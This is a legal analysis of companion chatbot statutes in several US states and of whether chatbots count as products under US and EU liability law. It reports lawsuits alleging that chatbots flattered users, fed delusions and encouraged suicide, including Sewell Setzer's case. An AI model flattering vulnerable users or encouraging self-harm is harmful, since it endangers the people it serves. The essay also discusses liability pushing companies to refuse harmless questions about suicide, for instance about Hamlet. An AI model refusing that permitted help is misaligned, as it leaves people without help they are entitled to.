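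The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of its maker's intentions. It covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". It mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions as ways of meeting those needs, but does not define "social needs".

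The law excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm. The third exclusion covers stand-alone voice devices that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, so a smart speaker that remembers its owner's troubles would not qualify.

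New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, is mainly about behaviour. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things:

1. remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences to personalise the conversation
2. asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt
3. keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

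The word "and" joins these three conditions, so a system that meets only two is outside the law. The word "designed" also makes the maker's intentions relevant.

Colorado's HB 26-1263, which the governor signed on 29 May 2026, leaves companionship out of its basic definition. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the act covers AI systems open to the general public that "primarily" simulate human conversation and interaction through adaptive text, images or sound. Companionship matters to one of the duties, which requires a company that knows a user is a minor to take technically feasible steps to prevent statements that simulate emotional dependence. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

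Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban AI companions for minors, defines them by intent, covering systems designed or marketed to simulate companionship or emotional relationships. A company could avoid such a definition by advertising its chatbot as an assistant. The EU's intended purpose test has the same weakness.

Washington and Oregon also passed companion chatbot laws in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, Oregon follows New York's approach and Washington follows California's, but without the phrase about social needs. The forum expects that Washington's law could reach tutoring systems and general chatbots. The National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) describes it as covering companions rather than chatbots in general. The law does not take effect until January 2027, so no court has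 had to choose between these readings.

### Three products under four definitions

This section uses three invented products as examples. The first is an app in which users chat with fictional characters who remember the story so far. The second is a general assistant that remembers past conversations. The third is a clothing shop's help bot, which answers questions about orders and forgets each customer afterwards.

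| Product | California | New York | Colorado | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play app | Covered | Covered if the characters ask emotional questions unprompted | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Depends on its behaviour and marketing | Probably covered | Probably outside |
| Shop's help bot | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

General assistants are hard to classify. They can hold a friendly conversation and remember the user, and people do not use them "only" for productivity, so California's exclusion probably doesn't apply to them. LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* gives ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot covered by SB 243.

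Suppose a woman in New York tells an AI assistant on Monday that she has left her husband, and on Thursday asks it for a lasagne recipe. If it gives her the recipe and asks how she is coping, it has shown all three behaviours in the state's definition, because it has used what it remembers about her, asked an unprompted question about her feelings, and continued a dialogue about her personal life. If it only gives her the recipe, it probably hasn't, at least in that exchange. The company could make the definition less likely to apply by instructing the model not to raise feelings first. That might make the assistant less likely to foster dependence, but if the woman later wrote that she wanted to die, the company could argue that it had no duty to refer her to a crisis line.

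The company could also argue that it built memory to make the assistant useful, not to simulate a relationship. New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A system must meet both the design and marketing requirements, so advertisements showing people talking through a bad day would weaken the company's claim.

Colorado legislators excluded shopping bots and workplace tools from the definition, which they would hardly have needed to do if software that performs tasks through conversation were already outside it. This makes it hard to accept an argument that a company might make to the state's Attorney General, that its assistant falls outside the definition because it "primarily" completes tasks and uses conversation only as an interface.

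The shop's bot stays outside the companion chatbot laws as long as it handles only shop business. If the shop ran it on a general language model, added memory and let it chat about anything, a lonely customer might start using it for company. California's exclusion would then be in doubt because it requires that a bot be used "only" for the listed purposes, and New York's customer service exclusion requires "solely". Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that SB 243 could reach website chatbots with apparently harmless purposes. Colorado's exclusion covers tools "primarily designed" for shopping and customer service, so an occasional personal conversation would not remove it. The shop can protect itself in California by limiting the bot's topics and memory.

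California imposes fairly light duties on operators of companion chatbots. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled, which is unlikely with a well-known assistant. It must have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, publish details of it, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. By default, it must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break every three hours. However, anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a company with millions of users faces more risk from the uncertain definition than the duties alone would create.

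### How the exclusions grew

An earlier version of SB 243 had the same capability test as the final law, but California State Assembly analysts listed customer service as the earlier version's only exclusion. The final law also excludes productivity and research tools, game characters and some voice devices. Legislators kept a definition that could cover almost any fluent chatbot but excluded particular products. This protects businesses whose products are on the list more than businesses that later develop a new kind of product.

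Colorado's *House Bill 26-1263* changed more, from six exclusions when it was introduced in February 2026 to eleven in the House version of April. The additions include exclusions for shopping assistants, theme parks, health care and school tools.

The House also narrowed some exclusions. The original text exempted a chatbot limited to a narrow topic, regardless of what users could get it to discuss. The House accepted an amendment by Representative Sean Camacho, one of the bill's sponsors, that exempts such a chatbot only if it cannot generate sexual material or maintain a dialogue about suicide or self-harm. It added the same condition to the exemption for voice and text assistants on consumer devices.

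The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* then loosened the condition for device assistants by replacing "maintain" with "encourage". A phone assistant that can discuss suicide at length, but cannot encourage such a dialogue, could therefore qualify for the exclusion and avoid the crisis-referral duty. The committee also restored an exclusion that the House had dropped for features inside other software, but only for features that are not designed to simulate companionship and are not part of a social media platform. The full Senate passed four more amendments before the final vote.

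The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) lists the state's Department of Law, the Colorado Bankers Association, the Colorado Hospital Association and the Kempe Foundation, a children's charity, among those who testified to amend the bill at the House committee hearing on 26 March. The hearing record does not list the changes they wanted. The National Parents Union opposed the bill, and the Colorado PTA, a parent-teacher group, supported it.

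The health-care exclusions are the easiest to connect to a witness, since hospitals would benefit from them directly, but they are also the least carefully drafted. The House text exempts any chatbot used by an organisation covered by Colorado's medical malpractice statute, whatever the chatbot does. A hospital could therefore offer lonely patients a companion without the reminders or crisis protocol that a role-play app would need. Medical organisations' other legal duties do not necessarily require them to tell patients that the companion is software.

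### The vetoed California bill

In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, including encouraging self-harm and engaging in sexual exchanges. Its supporters included California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and the state branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics.

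Newsom objected that the restrictions were so broad that they could lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". The technology trade group CCIA (2025) had made a similar argument in a coalition letter asking him to veto the bill. The coalition wrote that the bill would treat a developer that intended its chatbot for everyone as intending it for children, unless the developer explicitly excluded them. It also argued that a ban would violate older teenagers' free speech rights.

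Newsom had a point, because language models sometimes fail and their developers know it. If a well-guarded assistant gave a forbidden answer once in a million replies and minors received ten million replies a day, it would fail about ten times a day. A company could hardly call those failures unforeseeable, so its safest course would be to exclude everyone under 18. Many supporters may have wanted that for role-play apps, but excluding minors from a general assistant would also take away a tool that students use for schoolwork.

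Much of this problem came from the safety standard, so lawmakers could have changed that standard instead of narrowing the definition. SB 243 requires "reasonable measures" to keep sexual images from minors, and a similar standard in AB 1064 would have let a company offer an imperfect but carefully tested assistant. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign. The child advocacy group had sponsored the bill and had reason to be angry, but Newsom's objection was reasonable regardless of the lobbying.

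Newsom promised a new bill for 2026 that would build on SB 243, and Bauer-Kahan planned to reintroduce AB 1064. Common Sense Media and OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, prepared rival ballot measures. OpenAI's largely reflected existing law, according to CalMatters (2026), while Common Sense's would have banned children's access to some AI systems. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Several online safety groups said its protections were insufficient.

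The merged measure would have required companies to identify young users, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. This duty would make the definition of a companion less important, because some protections can depend on the user's age instead of the type of chatbot. But a company can't identify minors without estimating or checking adults' ages too. Two 2026 California bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, also focused on minors, with risk assessments, limits on targeted advertising, and tools for parents to limit chatbot time.

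### How often people use assistants as companions

The most detailed figures come from AI companies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, classified a large sample of messages and found that about 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were games or role-play. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude sought emotional support, advice or similar help, and that companionship and role-play together were less than 0.5%.

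These small shares represent large totals. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so 1.9% is about 340 million messages. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million of 800 million users. A companion app with 20 million users would reach that number only if 6% of them showed such signs.

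Both companies had an interest in showing that people mostly use their products for practical tasks. Automated classification can also miss companionship when someone discusses a recipe mainly because they want company. The two usage studies cover adults, while most of the strictest rules in the laws protect minors. A Pew Research Center survey published in February 2026 found that 12% of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. That is a much larger share than the message counts might suggest, though the survey counted people rather than messages.

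A definition based on purpose would correctly exclude general assistants, because companionship is a minor use of them, but it would also leave out most of the people in crisis whom the referral duty is meant to help. The need for a referral depends on what the user has written, so it makes sense to apply the duty to any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation. Colorado comes closest to this approach.

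The case for wide coverage is weaker for other duties. Someone who has worked on a spreadsheet with an assistant for four hours gains little from a reminder that it isn't human, yet MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado among the states that require one every three hours for all users. Legislators could apply such duties to conversations instead of products. OpenAI and Anthropic have classified conversations automatically to produce their statistics, and a similar classifier could trigger a reminder when a chat becomes companionship. This would require software to assess private conversations as they happen, but a company already needs something similar to notice that a user is suicidal.

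## Whether a chatbot is a product or a service in US courts

Companion chatbot laws set companies' duties in advance, but a person harmed by a chatbot usually sues under older liability law that judges developed for physical goods such as cars and water heaters. The company usually argues that its software is not a product. Whether the court agrees usually determines if the person can rely on strict liability or must prove that the company was careless. In the best-known ruling on a chatbot, a Florida federal court in 2025 treated it as a product for some purposes only.

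### What American law treats as a product

Strict liability suits mass-produced goods sold to strangers. Service buyers normally deal directly with the provider, which makes negligence easier to prove, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The article argues that social media fits neither description well.

Courts often take their definitions from the Restatements, summaries of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Second Restatement, which Florida follows, gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count as products when the context of their distribution and use is "sufficiently analogous" to that of tangible goods.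 Services are not products, even when a business sells them.

A chatbot has features of both a product and a service. It resembles a product because millions of people download the same app, some pay a monthly fee, and no employee attends to any of them. It resembles a service because the model stays on the company's computers and generates a new reply for each user. A company could argue that its chatbot is a service because customers never hold a copy of the model, but that argument is weak, since electricity can be a product even though its buyers don't own the power station. The variety of replies is a better argument for the company.

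Companies also argue that a chatbot's output consists of ideas, which courts have generally refused to treat as products. Judges have rejected strict liability claims over the video game Mortal Kombat, the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, and films and websites that had allegedly inspired a killer. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not strictly liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on it. The judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. People can use a chatbot like the encyclopedia or like the chart, sometimes within the same conversation.

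Classifying a chatbot as a product helps an injured person in several ways. She does not have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, which chatbot companies regularly dispute. She can also sue other firms that helped make or sell the product. In California, once she shows that a design caused her injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Without that rule, she would have to prove what the company should have done differently, using evidence that the company mostly holds.

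### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized Garcia's allegations in a 2025 order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Garcia alleged that Sewell downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. He became attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, exchanged romantic and sexual messages with them, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told one character that he could "come home" to her immediately. The character urged him to, and he killed himself moments afterwards.

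Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was a service, so product law did not apply, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims because users had a right to receive the characters' words.

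On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that courts do not usually classify ideas, images or words as products, and noted that they disagree about whether online platforms are products. A California state judge had found Facebook "more akin to a service", while a federal judge in the same state had let claims over particular features of social media proceed. Conway relied on a Florida case about a crash involving a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft. The judge there had treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim concerned an allegedly distracting defect in the app rather than any idea it expressed.

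Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Garcia had complained about what the characters said about sex and suicide. She had also complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia was suing over flaws in the app itself, not over the "ideas or expressions" it contained.

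The order also kept Google in the case. A company that supplies a component is liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective, or if the company substantially took part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied the specialised computing that the app needed. Conway found this enough for the claim to proceed. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

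### What the Garcia order left open

When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, titled its briefing on the order *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, which claims more than such an order can establish.

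A higher court might have settled more, but defendants in federal court cannot automatically appeal when they lose a motion to dismiss, as the free-speech group FIRE notes in its account of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. They need permission. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, by the lawyer Gary Rinkerman (2026), reports that Judge Conway refused it in *Garcia* in July 2025.

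The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the agreement in principle covered families from several states, with secret terms and no admission of liability in the filings. No jury will therefore decide whether Character.AI's design was defective in Sewell's case, and no appeals court will use the case to review the distinction between an app's design and its ideas.

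### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants compared chatting with a character to playing a video game or using social media, both of which the Supreme Court has linked to protected expression. Conway wrote that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) were speech. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves content decisions to AI. Conway concluded only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage".

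Conway's treatment of the speech question is the weakest part of her order. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that strings of words are speech by definition and that the only sensible question is who the speaker is. Users also have an interest in what they read, whoever or whatever wrote it. Goldman criticises Conway for not discussing *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois federal judge rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive. That judge thought expression deserves the most protection when it affects people most.

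Calling the output speech would not end these cases, because American law allows liability for some speech, including fraud and defamation. In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss Robert Starbuck's claim that Google's AI had defamed him (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Starbuck did not need to call the AI a product, but he had to rely on false statements about himself. Most families in the suicide cases cannot bring such a claim, since a chatbot that encourages someone's despair may not say anything false about anyone.

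Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is another possible defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a social network can use it against claims over users' posts. YouTube and TikTok raised it, with the First Amendment as an alternative, in a California case that ended in the *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*. Section 230 suits a chatbot less well because the company's own model composes the reply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. A company has a better argument when its chatbot repeats a web page or a user's own words.

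The two defences are in tension. To use Section 230, a company has to say that the words came from someone else, but its free speech claim is strongest if the words are its own. Goldman notes that by relying on listeners' rights, Character Technologies avoided saying whether it was the publisher. Plaintiffs are preparing for both defences. Vandana Joshi, for example, is suing OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she claims ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. According to Rinkerman, she tries to refute the Section 230 defence before OpenAI has raised it.

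### Harmful words that come from training

Conway's distinction between design and content is easy to apply to the Lyft app, since a screen that distracts a driver does so whatever words are on it. The two are much harder to separate in a language model.

Suppose a company trains its chatbot partly on users' ratings, and users tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. The model learns to agree, and it agrees with a man who writes that his family would be better off without him. No engineer wrote or approved that reply. If the man kills himself and his widow sues, she can accurately say that the company designed a system to flatter people, and the company can accurately say that she is suing over what one reply said.

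One way to sort such claims is to ask whether the plaintiff can describe the defect without referring to what the chatbot said:

| Alleged defect | Can she describe it without the chatbot's words? |
|---|---|
| No check on users' ages | Yes |
| No way to report a harmful conversation | Yes |
| Memory that stores intimate details | Yes |
| Human mannerisms | Partly: a "typing" signal is a feature of the screen, but a stutter is in the text |
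| No filter for indecent material | Partly: the missing filter is a feature, but what it should block depends on content |
| Training that rewards agreement | Partly: the method is a design choice, but it does harm only through replies |
| One reply that encouraged suicide | No |

Conway's reason for treating the Character.AI claims as design claims was that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". But every sentence from a language model is possible only because of how its developers built it, just as every scene in Mortal Kombat was possible only because someone programmed it. If this kind of causation were enough, the exception for ideas would disappear.

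Goldman concludes that the distinction is "illusory". He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are themselves the developer's expression. He also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks because the Constitution forbids the government to require them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month after Conway's order by upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The decision would not necessarily allow the same requirement for an ordinary chatbot, but it helps plaintiffs who complain that a child had sexual conversations with a chatbot.

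Courts could still distinguish a model from a game or a book. An author chooses a message and sends it to everyone, whereas a developer chooses a training method that makes some kinds of reply more or less frequent, and testers can measure how frequent. If method A produced encouragement of suicide in 60 out of 10,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis, and method B did so in 3, a jury could find method A defective on those figures without judging whether any idea is too dangerous to express.

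The figures would then include the burden on free speech too. Suppose method B also makes the chatbot refuse 4% of harmless conversations about suicide, such as a student's questions about *Hamlet*, compared with 1% under method A. If such conversations are ten times as common as real crises, method B prevents 57 dangerous replies but causes 3,000 extra refusals, or about 53 for each dangerous reply prevented. Many people would accept that. But a company that faces damages for dangerous replies and not for refusals has a reason to go much further and refuse to discuss suicide at all. That could leave a suicidal user with nobody to talk to at night, which is a better argument against strict liability than the claim that a chatbot's words deserve the same protection as a novel.

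### Winning without the label

A court can reject the product label and still let an injured person win a negligence claim. K.G.M., a young Californian, sued social media companies over harm she attributed to using their apps from childhood. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court had ruled in 2023 that product liability did not apply to the platforms but that negligence claims could continue. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

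The verdict shows that the product label is less decisive than companies and plaintiffs sometimes suggest, because a company can be careless in choosing features whether or not the result is a product. Conway allowed Garcia's negligence claim to proceed on similar reasoning. She held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk, so they owed a duty to reduce it.

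Plaintiffs have to prove more in a negligence case, though. K.G.M.'s lawyers had to show a jury what the companies knew and how they responded, in a trial that lasted weeks. A family suing a small chatbot developer may find few internal records, since a firm that never studied a risk has no documents about it. Holding that firm liable would be easier under strict liability.

Plaintiffs can also sue under statutes. The EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit filed in November on behalf of a 13-year-old girl. Google's Gemini allegedly helped her plan her suicide. She claims defective design and negligence, but also a breach of California's companion chatbot law, which lets injured people sue whether or not courts consider a chatbot a product.

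### The cases against OpenAI

Most of the American lawsuits against OpenAI over psychological harm are in California state courts. In an order dated 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve of them as proceeding JCCP 5431 (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

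The proceeding's name does not decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Murphy's order deals only with where and how the courts will handle the cases. The plaintiffs had proposed the name "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". Murphy also paused any challenges to the claims until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the coordination, and two of the plaintiffs opposed it.

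Garcia's lawyers also brought many of these claims, and they framed them to fit Conway's distinction. They list persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", pressure to keep the conversation going and availability at all hours, rather than particular sentences. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, but Joshi's lawyers reply in the Florida case that the company has also described it as a product. Technology companies call almost everything they sell a product, so this argument is useful with a jury but should matter little to a judge.

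Whether a chatbot is a product or a service may matter more in Joshi's case than in the others, because she is suing over a stranger's crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The lack of a duty is a strong defense to negligence, since the law rarely makes one person responsible for another's violence, but it is a weaker defense to a strict liability claim. Even under strict liability, Joshi would still have to show that a defect, rather than the gunman's decision, caused the deaths.

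*Lyons v. OpenAI* could lead to conflicting rulings on whether ChatGPT is a product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, which allegedly fed his belief that people were conspiring against him. His mother's estate sued in state court and his own estate sued in federal court, both with strict liability claims. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case in favour of the state one, and he refused on 13 April 2026. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, because it concerns the killing while the federal case concerns the suicide. Courthouse News adds that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law.

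Seeborg did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product. Both cases can continue, so one court could treat ChatGPT as a product and another could treat it as a service, even though both cases involve the same conversations. Federal judges have to predict how California's highest court would decide a question of state law, so only that court could impose one answer.

### Google's Gemini

The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself, sued Google in March 2026. Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that his family claims the chatbot's tone changed once he started using its voice version, Gemini Live.

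In its motion to dismiss, Google argues that the complaint contains allegations about design but is really about the chatbot's output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Google says that courts have consistently rejected such claims to avoid difficult First Amendment questions. It also argues that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" do not suit product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

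Google's argument about consistency is too strong after Conway's order, which let a similar claim against Google itself proceed. The argument from dynamic output is more serious, because a jury can't easily reproduce a conversation that depended on months of earlier ones, whereas it can examine a faulty ladder. But Google keeps the logs and can rerun the model, so it can find out how often Gemini behaves this way much more easily than the family can.

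### An insurer that calls ChatGPT a service

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff wants ChatGPT treated as a service. Nippon Life, an insurer, had settled a dispute with a woman over disability benefits. She later used ChatGPT, which allegedly encouraged her doubts about her lawyer's advice and helped her reopen the case with many court filings. The insurer sued OpenAI in an Illinois federal court in March 2026, arguing among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence.

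That argument makes sense only if ChatGPT provides legal advice as a service, as a lawyer would. Calling ChatGPT a product would also do little for Nippon Life, because strict liability normally covers injury to people and damage to other property, and the insurer lost only money, mostly on lawyers to answer the filings. OpenAI would like ChatGPT to count as a service in the California cases but not as a legal service in Illinois. It can consistently say that it provides a general software service and no professional advice, though this will be harder to maintain as ChatGPT's legal answers become more useful.

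### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question by statute, as the EU has done for software generally. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin (D-IL) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court. Developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. A business that used someone else's system could be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights.

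The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties have since called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to make companies work harder to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

The bill's definition is very broad, covering software that makes or assists predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions through machine learning, statistical or symbolic models, or other computational methods. That could include a route planner or a spreadsheet template, a problem the EU also had with its first definition of an AI system. The breadth matters less here than in a law that requires paperwork, because a spreadsheet maker would be liable only if its product injured someone. It would still have to defend itself against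 claims that courts now dismiss early.

Critics of wider liability also worry that fewer companies could build on AI models. Goldman thinks that the *Garcia* ruling on Google could make any company that licenses its model strictly liable for other firms' apps, so that large developers would offer only their own. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida based its ruling on Google's considerable involvement with one customer, which is narrower than holding a company liable merely for selling access to a model. But the court counted computing services as part of that involvement, and many suppliers provide them. A small developer with a few customers may also be unable to insure against a rare but very large claim. Congress could address part of this concern by limiting component suppliers' liability to defects that they knew about or could have found by testing.

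The AI LEAD Act would not remove the argument about speech either, because Congress can't put a chatbot's words outside the First Amendment by classifying the chatbot as a product for liability purposes. A judge would still have to separate a defect in the system from an objection to its ideas. The Act would mainly stop companies from winning at the outset by calling their software a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually viewed software as a service and may not extend strict liability to language models, and the Act would end that uncertainty.

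### When the company cannot pay

Even plaintiffs who clearly win on whether a chatbot is a product or a service can collect only what the defendant can pay. Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported that month. According to the company, a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company had once been worth more than $1 billion.

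People with injury claims are usually unsecured creditors, who share what remains after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. If those took $20 million of a $32 million sale, and injured families and other unsecured creditors had valid claims of $120 million, each would receive ten cents on the dollar. The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets can normally take them free of old claims, so the app can keep operating while the families' claims remain against the bankrupt company.

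The product label could give such families someone else to sue. Under the component theory that Conway let proceed, they could seek the full amount from Google, but only if they showed that Google took a substantial part in building its technology into the app. A family harmed by a small company's chatbot that runs on an ordinary licensed model would have a much weaker claim against the model's supplier.

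## How the EU made software a product

American judges have to work out from older cases whether a chatbot is a product. In the EU, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product wherever it runs. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its treatment of chatbots is still open to argument, because its preamble excludes information from what counts as a product, and chatbots mostly produce information.

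### The doubt in the 1985 directive

Directive 85/374/EEC of 1985 made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they had not been careless. It defined a product as any movable item, and added electricity. Software inside a car was part of the car, and a program on a disk came with a physical object. But lawyers disagreed about whether a program was a product if people downloaded it or used it on the maker's servers, because it came with no physical object.

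Article 4(1) of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) lists software as a product, along with electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files. Recital 13 adds that the way a company supplies its software makes no difference, so software is still covered if customers rent online access instead of receiving a copy. The recital names AI systems as an example of software and treats their providers as manufacturers. Software is a wider category than the AI Act's "AI system". For example, a scoring formula that a credit officer wrote by hand counts as software once a computer runs it, even though it is not an AI system.

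More than one company can be liable for the same chatbot. A firm that sells it under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and so does the supplier of its language model if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either, which helps if one is bankrupt.

### Old products and late governments

A chatbot launched in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules even if it injures someone in 2028, unless its maker has substantially modified it. Where product safety law has no test for this, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Giving a chatbot control of the user's computer would probably qualify, and fixing a bug would not. Replacing the model with a more capable one is harder to classify. A company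 whose first risk assessment anticipated many upgrades could argue that the replacement was foreseen and the 1985 rules still apply.

Member states also have to pass their own laws by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith counted three that had finished by July: Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Twelve others, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had drafts. Another firm, Faegre Drinker, reported in June that many governments were behind schedule.

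A directive binds governments, and an injured person normally can't rely on it directly against a company. In a country that misses the deadline, she would sue under the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows, and they may be able to read "movable item" as including software. The new rules on evidence would be much harder to read into an old statute.

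### What stays outside

| Item | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its maker's servers | Yes | The way of supplying software is irrelevant |
| Live traffic data for a navigation system | Yes, as a component | The system needs it in order to work |
| Internet connection | No | It is outside the manufacturer's control |
| Design file for a 3D printer | Yes | It controls a machine |
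| E-book, film or source code by itself | No | It is information |
| Free program that volunteers publish | No | They supply it outside any commercial activity |

The directive also does not cover services as such. If a doctor relies on a chatbot and harms a patient, the patient would have to sue the doctor under national law but might have a claim against the chatbot's maker under the directive.

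The exemption for free and open-source software depends on the licence and on whether there is commercial activity, whereas the AI Act's relief for open-source models depends on the licence and on developers publishing information. A developer loses the software exemption by charging for the software, or by collecting personal data for anything beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. A manufacturer that builds a volunteer's code into a paid product is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteer is not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its other services, since free supply can still be commercial.

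### Harm and proof

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

Recital 21 describes psychological damage as a doctor-certified condition that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. A companion chatbot that drives a user into clinical depression could therefore create liability, but humiliation alone could not. If a user kills himself, the harm counts as death, though his family would still have to link it to a defect.

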